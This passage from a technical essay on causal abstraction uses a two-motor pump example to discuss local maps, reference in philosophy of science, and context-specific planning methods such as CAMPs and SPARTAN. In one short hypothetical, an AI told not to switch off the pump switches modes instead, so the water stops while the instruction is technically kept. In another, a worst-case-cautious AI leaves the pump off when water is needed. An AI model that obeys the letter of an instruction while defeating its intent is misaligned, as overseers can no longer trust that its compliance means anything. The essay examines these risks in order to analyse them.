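Here d_H measures how far apart two high-level states are, and δ is the translation of inputs that minimizes the error. The error is zero exactly when the high-level model is an abstraction in the strict sense. Their main example is a climate model of the Pacific, in which a few high-level states, including El Niño, summarize detailed maps of wind and sea temperature. The summary predicts the effects of wind changes only roughly, but it is still informative.

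If inputs have probabilities, we can instead average the error over inputs and take the worst case only over interventions, or measure how often the error exceeds some threshold. The claim that P is A everywhere looks quite different under these measures. Let the distance be how many of the two effects the map gets wrong when we set motor A.

| Measure | Mode 0 | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | All modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
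| Largest number of wrong effects | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Average number of wrong effects | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one effect is wrong | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Chance that both effects are wrong | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |

The figures in the last column, like an average accuracy score, do not show that the map is perfect in mode 0. Calculating the error separately for each context amounts to using approximate local maps.

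The choice of distance depends on what we want to know. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a researcher who doesn't care about one of the variables in a model and so gives it a weight of zero. In the pump example, someone who needs only the water can give the lamp a weight of zero. "P is A" then has an error of zero in mode 2.

The error can also depend on how we carry out an intervention. In the pump with the leak, we can switch the pump off in mode 0 in several ways. If we stop motor A and leave motor B as it is, the prediction that no water will flow is wrong 2% of the time, assuming that motor B is running half of the time. If we stop motor A and start motor B, it is wrong 4% of the time, and if we stop both motors, it is never wrong. Beckers and colleagues handle this with an *intervention distribution*, which gives the probability of each low-level way to carry out a high-level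 intervention. They point out that when we set a room to 70°F, we don't consider superheating one corner and freezing the rest, although this could produce the same average temperature.

They also mention that the ideal gas law applies only to gases in equilibrium, and that the purpose of an abstraction is often to exclude such rare exceptions. An approximate abstraction does this by giving the exceptions a low weight. A local map would instead make equilibrium part of the context and apply only in that context. Giving exceptions a low weight works well if they are rare, but it works badly for the pump, where mode 2 accounts for a third of all states.

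The two methods also lead to different descriptions of what has gone wrong. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that almost perfectly implements a test of whether two things are the same, but gives the wrong result for one pair. They find it natural to say that the network *misrepresents* this pair as the same, which makes sense if the network's task is to recognize sameness. That description fits the pump in mode 2 less well, because the AI's model correctly represents the water as flowing and the lamp as dark, and the fault lies in the person's concept.

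### Other ways to be partial

Xia and Bareinboim propose a different solution for concepts that group things with different effects. Their *projected abstraction* treats a high-level value as a probability distribution over the low-level values it could stand for. In their example, two insurance companies offer two cheap plans and an expensive one. Customers with the first cheap plan get 90% of their claims approved, and customers with the second get only 10%, so the effect of "buying a cheap plan" is ambiguous. The first company sells the good cheap plan four times as often as the bad one, and the second does the reverse, so customers with a cheap plan get 74% of their claims approved at the first company and 26% at the second.

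Both companies sell both cheap plans, so knowing the company reduces the ambiguity of "cheap plan" without removing it. If each company sold only one of them, "cheap plan" would refer to a single plan at each company, and we could use one local map per company instead of a mixture. A projected abstraction can still make a prediction, but only by changing the high-level model. For the pump in mode 2, it would replace "the lamp lights up if the pump is on" with "the lamp lights up half the time, whether or not the pump is on". The new statement is true if P is A, but it omits the part of the person's model that made the lamp useful.

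A map can also cover only some of the *variables*. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) considers a coarse model of an ecosystem with humans, predators, deer and squirrels. One detailed model includes hunting but no predators. Another distinguishes wolves from eagles and red deer from fallow deer, but leaves out humans. Because neither covers the whole coarse model, Schooltink and Zennaro allow each map to cover only some of the coarse model's variables, and they test consistency only for those. They use these partial maps to combine data from several detailed models.

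This gives another way to handle the pump's mode 2. If we consider only P and the flow, then P is A, and the map is exact for all four settings of the motors. If we consider only P and the lamp, then P is B, and this map is also exact. But when only motor A is running, the pump is on according to the first map and off according to the second. A person who asks the AI whether the pump is on in mode 2 would therefore have to say why they want to know.

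## Leaving a concept undefined or mapping it differently

In mode 0, "the pump is on" refers to motor A, but the map that establishes this is undefined in the other two modes. In mode 1, we can map the concept to motor B instead. In mode 2, we could map it to either motor or leave it undefined whenever the two disagree. Philosophers have faced similar choices about mental states and the terms of outdated scientific theories, and some of their arguments also apply to the pump.

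### One concept realised in two ways

Motor B is chosen in mode 1 because it has the same effects there as motor A has in mode 0. Starting it makes water flow and lights the lamp. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam defended *functionalism*, which treats mental states similarly. On this view, a state is pain because of its causes and effects, so a human and an octopus can both be in pain even if their nervous systems work quite differently. Philosophers call such a state *multiply realised*. Jerry Fodor later extended the idea to other sciences, using the example of money. Economic laws hold for both coins and banknotes, although the two have little in common physically.

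Geiger and colleagues suggest that parts of a neural network can get their content in a similar way, from the role of the high-level variable they correspond to. They use three criteria for whether part of a system represents a property: the part must carry information about the property, the system must use this information for its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property.

The AI's variable for motor A meets all three criteria in mode 0. It could misrepresent the pump if, for example, a faulty sensor showed a stopped motor as running. In mode 1, it fails the second criterion because the AI doesn't use it to predict the flow or the lamp. If the two motors usually run together, the variable still carries information about whether the pump is on, so a probe might wrongly identify it as the concept.

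One objection is that we now have two concepts with one name. Jaegwon Kim raised this against multiple realisation in the 1990s, using the example of jade. "Jade" is the name of two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every piece of jade we've tested was jadeite, we have little reason to expect the same results from nephrite.

We can decide between the two views by checking whether what we learn in one mode also holds in the other. Suppose a person who has only seen mode 0 notices that switching on the pump also makes the electricity meter run faster and the room noisy. In mode 1, motor B also uses electricity but is almost silent, so only the first finding carries over. "The pump is on" is therefore one concept for someone who needs the water or pays the bill, but two for someone who sleeps next door. Kim's objection is right about some effects and wrong about others, so we have to know which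 effects matter before we can count the concepts.

Geiger and colleagues apply the same kind of test to a child who has learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The child succeeds when one pair is shapes and the other is faces. If the child has a general concept of sameness and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we'd expect the child to succeed with arrows too. If the child fails, the internal state we took to represent sameness does so in a limited domain at best.

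### Limits on remapping

If we can choose a new map for every context, we may explain away mistakes. Suppose a bug makes the AI's model predict the flow and the lamp from motor B on Sundays in mode 0, although the real installation still uses motor A. We could claim that "the pump is on" refers to motor B on Sundays. The local map would be correct, since it compares only the two models, but the AI would still be wrong about the pump.

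The network that misjudges one pair when testing for sameness raises a similar problem. An algorithm that includes this mistake fits the network perfectly, so strictly speaking the network implements that algorithm and not the correct one. Geiger and colleagues argue that the correct algorithm may still explain more, because it is simpler and probably better at predicting other behaviour.

Geiger and colleagues also discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues. Suppose a network gives the right answers on a task, loses almost no information between layers, and is large enough to fit a given algorithm for that task. If we may rearrange the network's variables in any way we like, we can find a mapping on which it perfectly implements that algorithm, whichever one we chose. These mappings can be so complicated that Sutter and colleagues had trouble learning them even when they knew one existed.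 Geiger and colleagues accept that such a network implements the algorithm, but they don't think this explains much unless the mapping also predicts what the network does on new inputs.

Similarly, we can test a concept with several local maps by checking whether the rule for choosing a map works in new contexts. For example, we could try the rule "look at the motor that controls the flow and the lamp" in a fourth mode. We couldn't do this with a list that pairs mode 0 with motor A and mode 1 with motor B, because the list doesn't cover other modes. The rule also explains why mode 2 is different, since no single motor controls both the flow and the lamp in that mode.

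### Switching the mode

Using different maps in different modes causes a problem when the mode changes. Suppose the pump is in mode 0, with motor A running and motor B stopped, so the pump is on. If someone then changes the mode to 1, the pump is off even though nobody has touched a motor, and the person's model has no variable for the mode.

To see what has happened, we can write the two local maps as a single partial map with the cell {A, B, C}:

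$$\pi(a,b,c) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } c = 0 \\ b & \text{if } c = 1 \\ \text{undefined} & \text{if } c = 2 \end{cases}$$

The mode is therefore part of what P refers to, and changing the mode can change P.

| Motors | P in mode 0 | P in mode 1 | Effect of switching from mode 0 to mode 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 0 | 1 | turns the pump on |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 1 | 0 | turns the pump off |
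| A = 1, B = 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

The flow and the lamp change together with P, so the person sees exactly what they would see if someone had operated the pump. The problem is translating the intervention. Setting C to 1 is compatible with both values of P, so under the rule we took from Beckers and Halpern, it translates to doing nothing at the high level. But doing nothing leaves P unchanged in the person's model, while switching the mode changes P in two of the four rows.

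### Three replies

**One option is to forbid the intervention.** Beckers and Halpern describe the allowed interventions as those we care about, for instance because we control the variables involved. If only the manufacturer can change the mode, the people who maintain the pump can reasonably exclude mode changes from the allowed interventions. Local maps exclude them automatically, because they allow only interventions that keep the system in the context.

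However, excluding an intervention from a definition doesn't prevent anyone from carrying it out. Suppose the AI also controls the installation, and we tell it not to switch off the pump. In mode 0, the local map translates this as "do not stop motor A". The AI could then change the mode to 1 while motor B is stopped. The water would stop flowing even though the AI had followed the translated instruction.

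**Adding the mode to the person's model** is not enough on its own. If motor A is running in mode 0, the person knows that the pump is on and that the mode is 0, but whether the pump stays on in mode 1 depends on motor B, which the model still doesn't include. So the person also needs a variable S for the idle motor. Switching between modes 0 and 1 then swaps the values of P and S. The new model gives correct predictions, but in these two modes it contains as much detail as the AI's, because we can work out A and B from P, S and C. Geiger and colleagues call a rearrangement like this, which loses no information, a *translation*.

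Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, proposes something similar for the language of science. A description of what a term refers to can remain exactly true when theories change, if it includes the relevant experimental conditions. For example, "whatever makes the water flow and the lamp light up in mode 0" will still describe motor A, whatever we discover about the other modes. This keeps the concept usable within mode 0, but it doesn't help us predict what changing the mode will do.

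One reply is to count the switch as an intervention on P, which fits what the person sees. But setting the mode to 1 sometimes turns the pump on, so we can't just translate it as "switch the pump off". We have to specify the mode and the motor together. If we set the mode to 1, P is always 0 when we also stop motor B and always 1 when we also start it. Both of these joint interventions have a clear counterpart in the person's model, and the equation holds for them.

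We might also want to change the mode without affecting the pump. Starting from mode 0, we can do this by making motor B copy motor A when we switch to mode 1. An intervention usually sets a variable to a fixed value, but Geiger and colleagues also allow operations like this one, which they call *interventionals*. An interventional can replace a variable's function with any other function, including one with different inputs. Similarly, when control engineers switch a machine from manual to automatic control, they first match the new controller's output to the old one's so that the machine doesn't jolt.

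The best reply depends on who can change the mode and what the person needs. If nobody can change the mode, forbidding the intervention loses nothing. If the person wants to instruct an AI that can change it, the third reply is safer than the first, because under it "do not switch off the pump" also rules out switching to mode 1 while motor B is stopped. The person needs the second reply to predict the effects of a mode change.

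### When a concept changes its own context

So far the mode has changed only when someone changed it. Now suppose that motor A heats up as it runs. If the room is hot, a safety device changes the mode to 1 after 20 minutes. The mode is no longer independent of the concept, because P refers to motor A in mode 0, and motor A is also one of the causes of leaving mode 0.

Starting motor A in a hot room eventually takes the system out of the context, so we'd have to exclude starting motor A from the allowed interventions, even though starting the pump is the main thing we wanted the map for. If the device reacted instantly and in any weather, motor A would never run in mode 0, so P would always be 0 there. A local map must reach both values of P, so there would be no local map for mode 0.

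One solution is to give each moment its own variables. "The pump is on at 10:00" refers to motor A at 10:00 if the mode is 0 at that time. Starting the motor at 10:00 doesn't change the mode at 10:00, so the map is still correct about the flow and the lamp at that moment, but it doesn't cover 10:20. A person who assumes that a pump stays on until someone switches it off will be wrong. To avoid this mistake, the person has to learn something about overheating, or at least treat later times as unknown, much as a planner can send every departure from a context to a single "sink" state. Forbidding interventions on the mode wouldn't help, because nobody intervenes on it.

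We could also force the pump to stay in mode 0 by disabling the safety device. Motor A would then keep running while hot, which has never happened in this mode, so we have no data on whether the flow and the lamp would still follow motor A. The machine in the damp cabinet poses the same risk.

Data from a single context can also mislead, as with the dry soil. If the device switched out of mode 0 as soon as motor A ran in a hot room, the records from mode 0 would include a hot room only when the motor is stopped. Someone who saw only these records might conclude that the pump cools the room.

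### Newton's "mass"

In mode 2, no motor does everything that the person expects of the pump. The physics of mass provides a well-known example of the same problem. Relativity distinguishes two quantities. An object's *proper mass* m₀ is the same for every observer, whereas its *relativistic mass* m grows with its speed v:

$$m = \frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

Here c is the speed of light. At 10 kilometres per second, the two differ by less than one part in a billion. At 60% of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is 25% larger.

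Newton's physics has only one kind of mass. It defines momentum as mass times velocity, which is correct for relativistic mass, but it also treats mass as the same for all observers, which is correct for proper mass. In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field argued that there is no fact about whether Newtonians were referring to relativistic mass or proper mass. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, their word "mass" "partially refers" to both. On this view, a sentence about mass is true if it is true of both quantities, false if it is false of both, and otherwise neither true nor false.

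The same rule applies to the pump in mode 2, where the two candidates for P are motor A and motor B. Suppose only motor A is running, so water flows and the lamp is dark.

| Statement | If P is A | If P is B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump is on (P = 1) | true | false | neither |
| F = P | true | false | neither |
| L = P | false | true | neither |
| F = P and L = P | false | false | false |

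The last row shows that the person's model as a whole is false in this state, even though neither of its equations is false on its own. If the person asks the AI whether the pump is on, neither yes nor no is correct. A useful AI would instead tell them that their model of the pump doesn't apply here.

If both motors are running or both are stopped, the choice of candidate makes no difference. Field's rule therefore gives the map that, in mode 2, applies only when the motors are in the same state.

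The comparison isn't perfect, because the two kinds of mass diverge gradually as speed increases, whereas the motors either agree or don't. Even at 10% of the speed of light, the two masses differ by only about half a percent, so we can choose a tolerance and use "mass" without trouble below some speed. Modes 0 and 1 also have no counterpart in the case of mass. Newton's "mass" always has two candidates, although we can ignore the difference at low speeds, but in mode 0 motor B isn't a candidate for P because neither equation fits it.

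### Does "mass" have one referent after all?

Not everyone agrees that the reference of "mass" is indeterminate. Thomas Kuhn thought that Newton's and Einstein's theories use the word for different things, partly because mass is conserved in Newton's theory but can turn into energy in Einstein's. Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, replies that this follows only if there are many possible referents close together. If a bag of coins weighs 51 grams and each coin weighs about 5 grams, we conclude that there are ten coins rather than 10.2, because fractional coins don't exist. In a *sparse* space like this, we can make small errors and still refer to the same thing, whereas in a *dense* space, such as the space of all fractions, a slightly different description picks out a different object.

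Norton thinks that someone who takes our best theories as a guide to reality should regard the space of physical quantities as sparse. At low speeds, both theories assign the moon the same mass, apart from tiny errors, and there is no other quantity nearby for "mass" to refer to. So both theories refer to the moon's actual mass.

This is a good reply to Kuhn, but it doesn't refute Field, whom Norton doesn't discuss. Field's argument needs only two candidates that each fit part of what Newtonians believed, and a sparse space can contain two. For example, the pump in mode 2 has very few candidates, and two are tied. Norton's argument is more useful for approximate maps. If the pump has a small leak, motor A is still by far the best candidate for P in mode 0, so the leak doesn't change what the concept refers to.

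In a neural network, the space of candidates may well be dense. Geiger and colleagues note that much research assumes that concepts correspond to linear structures, such as directions in the space of a network's activations. Every direction has others arbitrarily close to it, so a slightly different set of test inputs could favour a slightly different direction. This is harmless if neighbouring directions have nearly the same effects, but researchers would have to check whether they do.

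In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau takes a position between Field's and Norton's. He accepts that nothing seems to decide which of a theory's assumptions define its terms and which are claims about the things defined. But he argues that the terms normally refer to the same things whichever assumptions we choose, so this doesn't matter.

Whether we define "the pump is on" by the flow or by the lamp makes no difference in modes 0 and 1, but it does in mode 2. This suggests a test for when to leave a concept undefined. We define the concept by each of its effects in turn, find the best map for each definition, and check whether the maps agree.

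### Words that work in patches

Mark Wilson's *Wandering Significance* (2006) questions whether even successful scientific words have one referent everywhere. In one of his examples, engineers measure the "hardness" of a metal by pressing a point into it, while geologists test which of two minerals scratches the other. On Wilson's view, such words have a patchwork of local uses, each with its own standards, and problems tend to arise when people apply conclusions from one use to another. These uses resemble a set of local maps, where we have to be careful when the mode changes. Wilson considers patchworks normal in successful concepts, so he wouldn't see the lack of a single map for the pump as a sign that the concept is defective.

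He also describes imaginary islanders who have never seen an aeroplane. They call an aeroplane a bird if they first see one in the air, and a house if they first find one lying in the jungle. In both cases they feel they are applying the word as they always have. People could extend "the pump is on" to mode 2 in the same accidental way. Someone who notices the water first will probably say the pump is on, and someone who notices the dark lamp first will say it is off. If the AI leaves the concept undefined in mode 2, people at least find out that they have a choice to make.

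### Undefined concepts in goals

A goal that contains the concept makes the choice more urgent, because an AI has to act even where the goal is unclear. AI safety researchers use the term *model splintering* for cases in which a concept loses its clear meaning because the AI has moved to a more detailed model or an unfamiliar situation. Suppose an AI was trained with a reward of 1 whenever the pump was on, and both motors always ran together during training. The reward could then have been

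$$R = \alpha A + (1 - \alpha) B$$

for any α between 0 and 1. All of these functions give the same reward during training, but they disagree as soon as only one motor is running. In mode 2, that disagreement also makes a difference to the water and the lamp.

De Blanc's approach would give each new state a probability of counting as "on". Suppose this probability is 0.9 when only motor A is running, and each running motor reduces the outcome's value by 0.3. Running motor A alone is then worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and running both is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the AI runs only motor A. If the person actually cared about the lamp, the AI has lost 0.3 in value and achieved nothing.

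Alternatively, the AI could treat the concept as undefined when the motors disagree, and judge each option by the lowest reward that any candidate meaning gives it. Running motor A alone is then worth 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, and running both is still worth 0.4. The AI therefore runs both motors, which gives the person what they want under either meaning. An undefined concept can still guide action, as long as the AI can reach states where the candidate meanings agree.

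This caution can stop the AI from doing something useful. If each motor subtracted 0.6, running both would be worth −0.2, so the AI would leave the pump off even if a person needed the water. Caution also protects us only against candidates on the AI's list. If the person cares about a third effect that nobody has thought of, all the candidates may agree and still be wrong.

The AI could also ask people how the word applies in mode 2. Someone who installed the pump to water a field can answer that the flow is what counts. But someone who has never had to distinguish the flow from the lamp may have no view, in which case their answer will be a new decision about how to use the word.

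## Planning with abstractions that hold in one context

An AI that stays in states where a concept has a clear meaning gives up some of its options. Some planning programs are restricted in a similar way, but to make the problem smaller and faster to solve. They use context-specific independence to find variables they can ignore in one part of the state space.

### Ignoring different variables in different regions

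A *Markov decision process* (MDP) describes a planning problem by its states, the available actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each state. A *policy* picks an action in every state, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Standard algorithms go through the states one at a time, and a problem with just 30 yes-or-no variables has more than a billion states.

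Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt, in *Exploiting Structure in Policy Construction*, gave an algorithm that finds optimal policies without listing all the states. In a later version of this work, *Stochastic Dynamic Programming with Factored Representations* (2000), they store action effects and rewards as decision trees and plan with the trees directly. The planner does one computation for each leaf, and a leaf can stand for a very large number of states.

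*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) calls an abstraction *nonuniform* if it can ignore a variable under some conditions only, whereas a uniform abstraction ignores the variable everywhere or nowhere. The example is a robot that fetches coffee and mail. If someone wants coffee, the robot has the coffee and it is in the office, the policy picks the same action whatever the values of the other variables. To find such groups of states, the planner first groups states by immediate reward. It then works backwards one step at a time and splits a group only where some variable changes the expected reward. It can also merge states with slightly different values, such as 5.3 and 5.2, but then the abstraction is only approximate.

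Suppose a planner for the pump earns a reward of 1 for every minute in which water flows. The mode and both motors each matter in some states, so a uniform abstraction has to keep all 12 combinations. A nonuniform abstraction needs only six groups, such as "mode 0 and motor A running", which includes states with motor B on or off.

This kind of abstraction covers the whole state space, and if it is exact, the planner loses nothing by using it. The 2000 paper reports significant time savings on some types of problem and identifies others on which the method does poorly. Trees are a bad fit for the alarm that sounds when exactly one of two motors is running, because every path has to test both motors. If the alarm instead sounds when an odd number of *n* motors are running, the tree has 2ⁿ leaves. Hoey, St. Aubin and colleagues (1999) replaced the trees with decision diagrams, in which branches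 can rejoin. In tests on problems with up to 63 million states, the diagrams needed up to thirty times fewer nodes than trees.

### Choosing a context in order to plan

A tree for the whole problem includes regions that the agent may never visit. *CAMPs* (Chitnis, Silver and colleagues, 2020) restricts the agent to one region and plans only there. In one test problem, a robot has to reach an object in a building with about 20 movable obstacles. Any obstacle could get in the way on some route, so none is irrelevant to the problem as a whole. But if the robot stays out of certain rooms, the obstacles there can't affect it, and the planner can leave out their positions.

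The robot imposes this context on itself, whereas the pump's mode has so far been something the AI finds already set. A context can also allow several values here, like the groups in a multinet. Formally, it consists of a set of variables *C* and a set 𝒞 of permitted joint assignments to them, for example "the robot is in room 1, 2 or 3". The method has four steps:

1. Choose a context.
2. Find the variables that can still affect the reward in this context.
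3. Drop all the others, except those that define the context, which the planner needs in order to check that the context holds.
4. Add a *sink state* with a reward of minus infinity and no way out. Every transition from a state or action that violates the context leads there.

The result is a *context-specific abstract MDP*, or CAMP. For the second step, a variable V is *relevant in the context* if there is a reward variable R (one that the reward depends on, such as the robot's position) and two times t < t′ for which

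$$V_t \not\perp R_{t'} \mid (C, \mathcal{C})$$

This means that V at one time and R at some later time are dependent even though the context holds. In Chitnis and colleagues' example, the weather is irrelevant to a household robot as long as the robot stays indoors. To predict what an action does in the smaller problem, the planner fills in arbitrary values for the dropped variables and uses the original transition probabilities. If those variables really are irrelevant, the choice of values makes no difference.

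A CAMP usually doesn't lead to the best policy for the full problem, because the best plan may leave the context. If the context excludes the only route to the object, the planner finds no plan at all. Chitnis and colleagues accept this because they also count planning time as a cost. They give each policy a score J for a task:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}] - \lambda \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{planning time}]$$

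Here λ is the penalty for each second of computation. In their two robot simulations, reaching the goal is worth 1,000, each step reduces this by 1%, and each second of planning subtracts 100. Suppose the shortest route has 6 steps and takes 5 seconds to find, while a detour through emptier rooms has 10 steps and takes 1 second to find. The shortest route then scores 941 − 500 = 441, and the detour scores 904 − 100 = 804.

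If every plan has some probability of leaving the context, however small, the infinite penalty gives every plan an expected reward of minus infinity, and the planner can't rank them. A context is therefore useful only if the agent can be sure of staying in it. Similarly, none of a local map's allowed interventions may take the system out of D.

One gap in the definition of relevance is that it considers each variable separately. If the reward depends on the alarm and each motor is on or off at random, we can't learn anything about the alarm from one motor alone. Both motors would count as irrelevant, even though together they determine whether the alarm sounds. The test that Chitnis and colleagues use in practice changes one variable while holding the others fixed, so it would identify both motors as relevant.

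The other gap is that both the definition and the test leave out influences on the context itself. In the pump with the safety device, the motor's temperature affects the mode but doesn't affect the flow while the mode stays at 0. On a plain reading, the planner would leave the temperature out of its model and then couldn't foresee that running motor A will end the context. This probably did no harm in the experiments, where the contexts concern things the agent controls, such as which room it is in. An obvious fix would be to treat the variables that define the context as reward variables too, since leaving the context does more harm than anything else.

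### Finding contexts and independences

Chitnis and colleagues give their program a simulator, a planner and a set of training tasks. The program has to work out the causal graph and the useful contexts itself.

The program builds candidate contexts by using "and" and "or" to combine variables that have few possible values, up to a fixed length. This excludes continuous variables, so a context like "the obstacle is more than a metre away" isn't available unless someone adds it by hand. The candidates always include the context that permits everything, so the program can fall back on the original problem.

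For each candidate context, the program then tests which variables influence which others:

- It samples 25 to 50 states and actions that satisfy the context.
- For each pair of variables V and W, it replaces the value of V with other sampled values and leaves everything else unchanged.
- If the simulator ever gives a different distribution for W at the next step, V influences W. Otherwise, the program treats W as independent of V in this context.

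The program finds the relevant variables by following these influences backwards from the reward. It sets the values itself, so limited data is less of a problem for it than for someone who only has records of normal operation. But it can still miss rare influences. If V matters in only 1% of the states in a context, the probability that 50 random states include none of them is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

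Chitnis and colleagues say that errors in the test do little harm, since at worst they exclude some candidate abstractions. That seems right when the test reports an influence that doesn't exist. But the test assumes that variables are independent until it finds a difference, so it probably misses real influences more often than it reports false ones, and the planner then drops variables that matter. The next step partly protects against this, because a context that leads to bad plans on the training tasks gets a low score.

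In that step, the program plans each training task once in every candidate context and records which context gives the highest J. A neural network is then trained to predict that context from a description of the task, such as an overhead image of the building. For a new task, the network picks a context, and the planner solves the resulting CAMP. Chitnis and colleagues expect this to be easier than learning a policy, because a context only has to allow at least one good path, while a policy has to get every step right.

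### How well it works

They tested the method in four domains with five planners:

- **Maze:** The agent has to reach a goal while obstacles move around at random. The planners are Monte Carlo tree search, breadth-first search and value iteration.
- **Dinner:** The agent makes ramen in the living room, a sandwich in the kitchen, or a steak, for which it has to go to the store. Only the rewards for the three meals differ between tasks. The planner is a standard program called Fast Downward.
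- **Building:** This is the robot among movable obstacles. The planner combines planning of tasks with planning of movements.
- **Table:** A robot has to move two red objects into bins without hitting 15 blue ones. If it grips only from above, it can ignore the blue objects. The planner is the same as in the building.

The table shows the average J over ten runs. "Context only" means the planner uses the sink state but keeps all the variables. The learned policy is a neural network that imitates the planner's solutions to the training tasks and also receives the task description.

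| Domain and planner | CAMP | Context only | Full problem | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, tree search | 70 | 25 | 6 | 5 |
| Maze, breadth-first search | 21 | 0.9 | −17 | −2 |
| Maze, value iteration | 25 | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| Dinner | −286 | −308 | −414 | −145 |
| Building | 896 | 707 | 242 | −0.3 |
| Table | 744 | 453 | 335 | −0.2 |

CAMPs scored higher than planning in the full problem every time. In the building and on the table, they sometimes earned more reward even before the deduction for planning, because the full planner reached its 60-second limit. An older algorithm designed specifically for robots among movable obstacles scored 826 in the building, which Chitnis and colleagues consider comparable to the 896 for CAMPs.

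The "context only" column matters most for context-specific independence because it separates the benefit of searching a smaller region from the benefit of dropping variables. In the building, restricting the search adds 465 points and dropping variables adds another 189. On the table, dropping variables helps more, adding 291 points after the restriction adds 118. These splits are rough because the "context only" results varied a lot between runs, but dropping variables helped in every row.

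CAMPs did worse than the learned policy in the dinner domain, where the tasks are so similar that a network can learn what to do from 20 examples, and running the network takes almost no time. With eight or fewer training tasks, CAMPs did better. In the other domains, the learned policy failed on new tasks.

All these scores depend on the penalty for planning time, which Chitnis and colleagues set separately for each planner, at between 0 and 250 per second. When they raised it in the dinner domain, the network learned to pick contexts that needed very little planning, and the rewards fell towards those of a random policy. A context chosen this way suits a particular reward and penalty, but a person's concepts may not apply in it. If the pump's planner gets a reward only for the flow, its CAMP for mode 2 keeps motor A and drops motor B and the lamp. The plan works, but the CAMP doesn't show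 that "the pump is on" has no clear meaning in this mode.

### World models with state-dependent graphs

CAMPs need a list of contexts. In other work, a program infers from the current state which influences are active. This is useful for a *world model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action.

In *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020) consider a robot with two arms. The arms can touch, so the full causal graph has arrows between them, but in most states they are too far apart to affect each other. A *local causal model* restricts every mechanism to a set of states 𝓛 and deletes the arrows that carry no influence there. An intervention is valid in the local model if the states before and after it are both in 𝓛. The set can be a region of continuous space, so defining it doesn't require a variable like the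 pump's mode. But 𝓛 can't be too small. If it contains only states in which motor A is running, motor A never varies, so its arrows disappear even in mode 0.

Pitis and colleagues use local models to create extra training data. Suppose we have two recordings of billiards in which two balls move without touching. We can combine the first ball's path from one recording with the second ball's path from the other, and the result is physically possible as long as the balls don't collide in it. The program checks this by recomputing the local graph for the combination. With 10 recordings of three balls that never touch, this gives up to 10³ = 1,000 combinations.

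Local independence in each recording isn't enough to justify combining their data, as they show with two rooms, one of which is icy. The condition of the floor is constant within each room, so it is independent of how things move there. But if we combine the dry room's floor with the icy room's movements, objects slide across a dry floor as if it were ice. Two regions can share data only if the same mechanisms also operate in both. The pump's modes 0 and 1 fail this condition because the flow depends on a different motor in each, which is also why the local map for one doesn't apply to the other.

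In a version of the game Pong, Pitis and colleagues trained an agent on recorded data only. With 25,000 recorded steps, adding an equal amount of recombined data raised its average success score from 13 to 44. With 250,000 steps, the score rose only from 78 to 85. They estimate that the method helped about as much as doubling the real data. In another game, with bouncing balls, the agent learned faster when the simulator supplied the true local graphs than when the program had to infer them. *MoCoDA* (2022) generalises the method by using a learned model of the dynamics to generate new data, which can suit a task that the recordings don't cover.

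Pitis and colleagues inferred the graphs using a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It represents each object separately and computes *attention* weights, which determine how much each object's representation draws on the others. They treated a large weight as an arrow in the graph. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) argue in *SPARTAN* that this is unreliable in more complex settings, because an ordinary transformer isn't penalized for attending to irrelevant objects.

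SPARTAN adds a gate between every two objects that is either open or closed. The current state determines the probability that it is open, and a closed gate lets no information through. Because information can also take detours through several layers, the program counts all the paths from one object to another. If Aˡ is the matrix of open gates in layer l and I is the identity matrix, the number of paths through L layers is

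$$\bar{A} = (A^L + I) \cdots (A^2 + I)(A^1 + I)$$

An entry of zero means that the first object can't influence the prediction for the second. Training minimises the expected number of paths while keeping predictions about as accurate as those of a network with every gate open. Lei and colleagues say the closest method to theirs is a 2024 one by Hwang and colleagues. That method also penalises dense graphs, but it picks the graph for each state from a learned list and needs direct access to the state, whereas SPARTAN can work from images.

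The next table shows how many arrows differ, on average, between the inferred graph and a reference graph.

| | SPARTAN | Ordinary transformer | One fixed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.5 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Physics game with balls and cannons | 1.2 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Real traffic | 6.8 | 10.6 | not tested |

SPARTAN's predictions were slightly better than the ordinary transformer's in the two games and slightly worse in traffic, so it lost almost no accuracy by leaving out arrows. The comparison also gave the ordinary transformer an advantage, because Lei and colleagues used the true graphs to choose the weight above which attention counted as an arrow. But they told SPARTAN which parts of each image belonged to which object, and they don't prove that it finds the right graph in general.

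A closed gate also supports a weaker conclusion than a vacuous arrow in the pump. Whether the gate between two billiard balls is open depends on where both balls are. If it is closed, small changes to one ball's position do not affect the other, but moving the ball to just in front of the other would open the gate. A planner can therefore rely on the missing arrow only for interventions that keep the gate closed.

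*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses SPARTAN in a network that generates a system's behaviour from a set of parameters. Here SPARTAN's penalty applies to the connections between the parameters and the parts of the system, producing a graph that shows which parameters affect which parts in the current state.

None of these systems maps a person's concepts to its own variables. The traffic experiment comes closest, because its reference graphs record which vehicles people considered relevant to the car's next movement. Lei and colleagues call these labels subjective, and the labels cover only the arrows between vehicles, which the people and the program already share as variables. For the pump, a model like SPARTAN might learn that the flow and the lamp both follow motor A in mode 0 and follow different motors in mode 2. To tell whether "the pump is on" refers to anything in either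 mode, we'd still have to supply the person's equations, F = P and L = P, and check whether a single function of the motors satisfies both.

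## Dividing a network's inputs among several causal models

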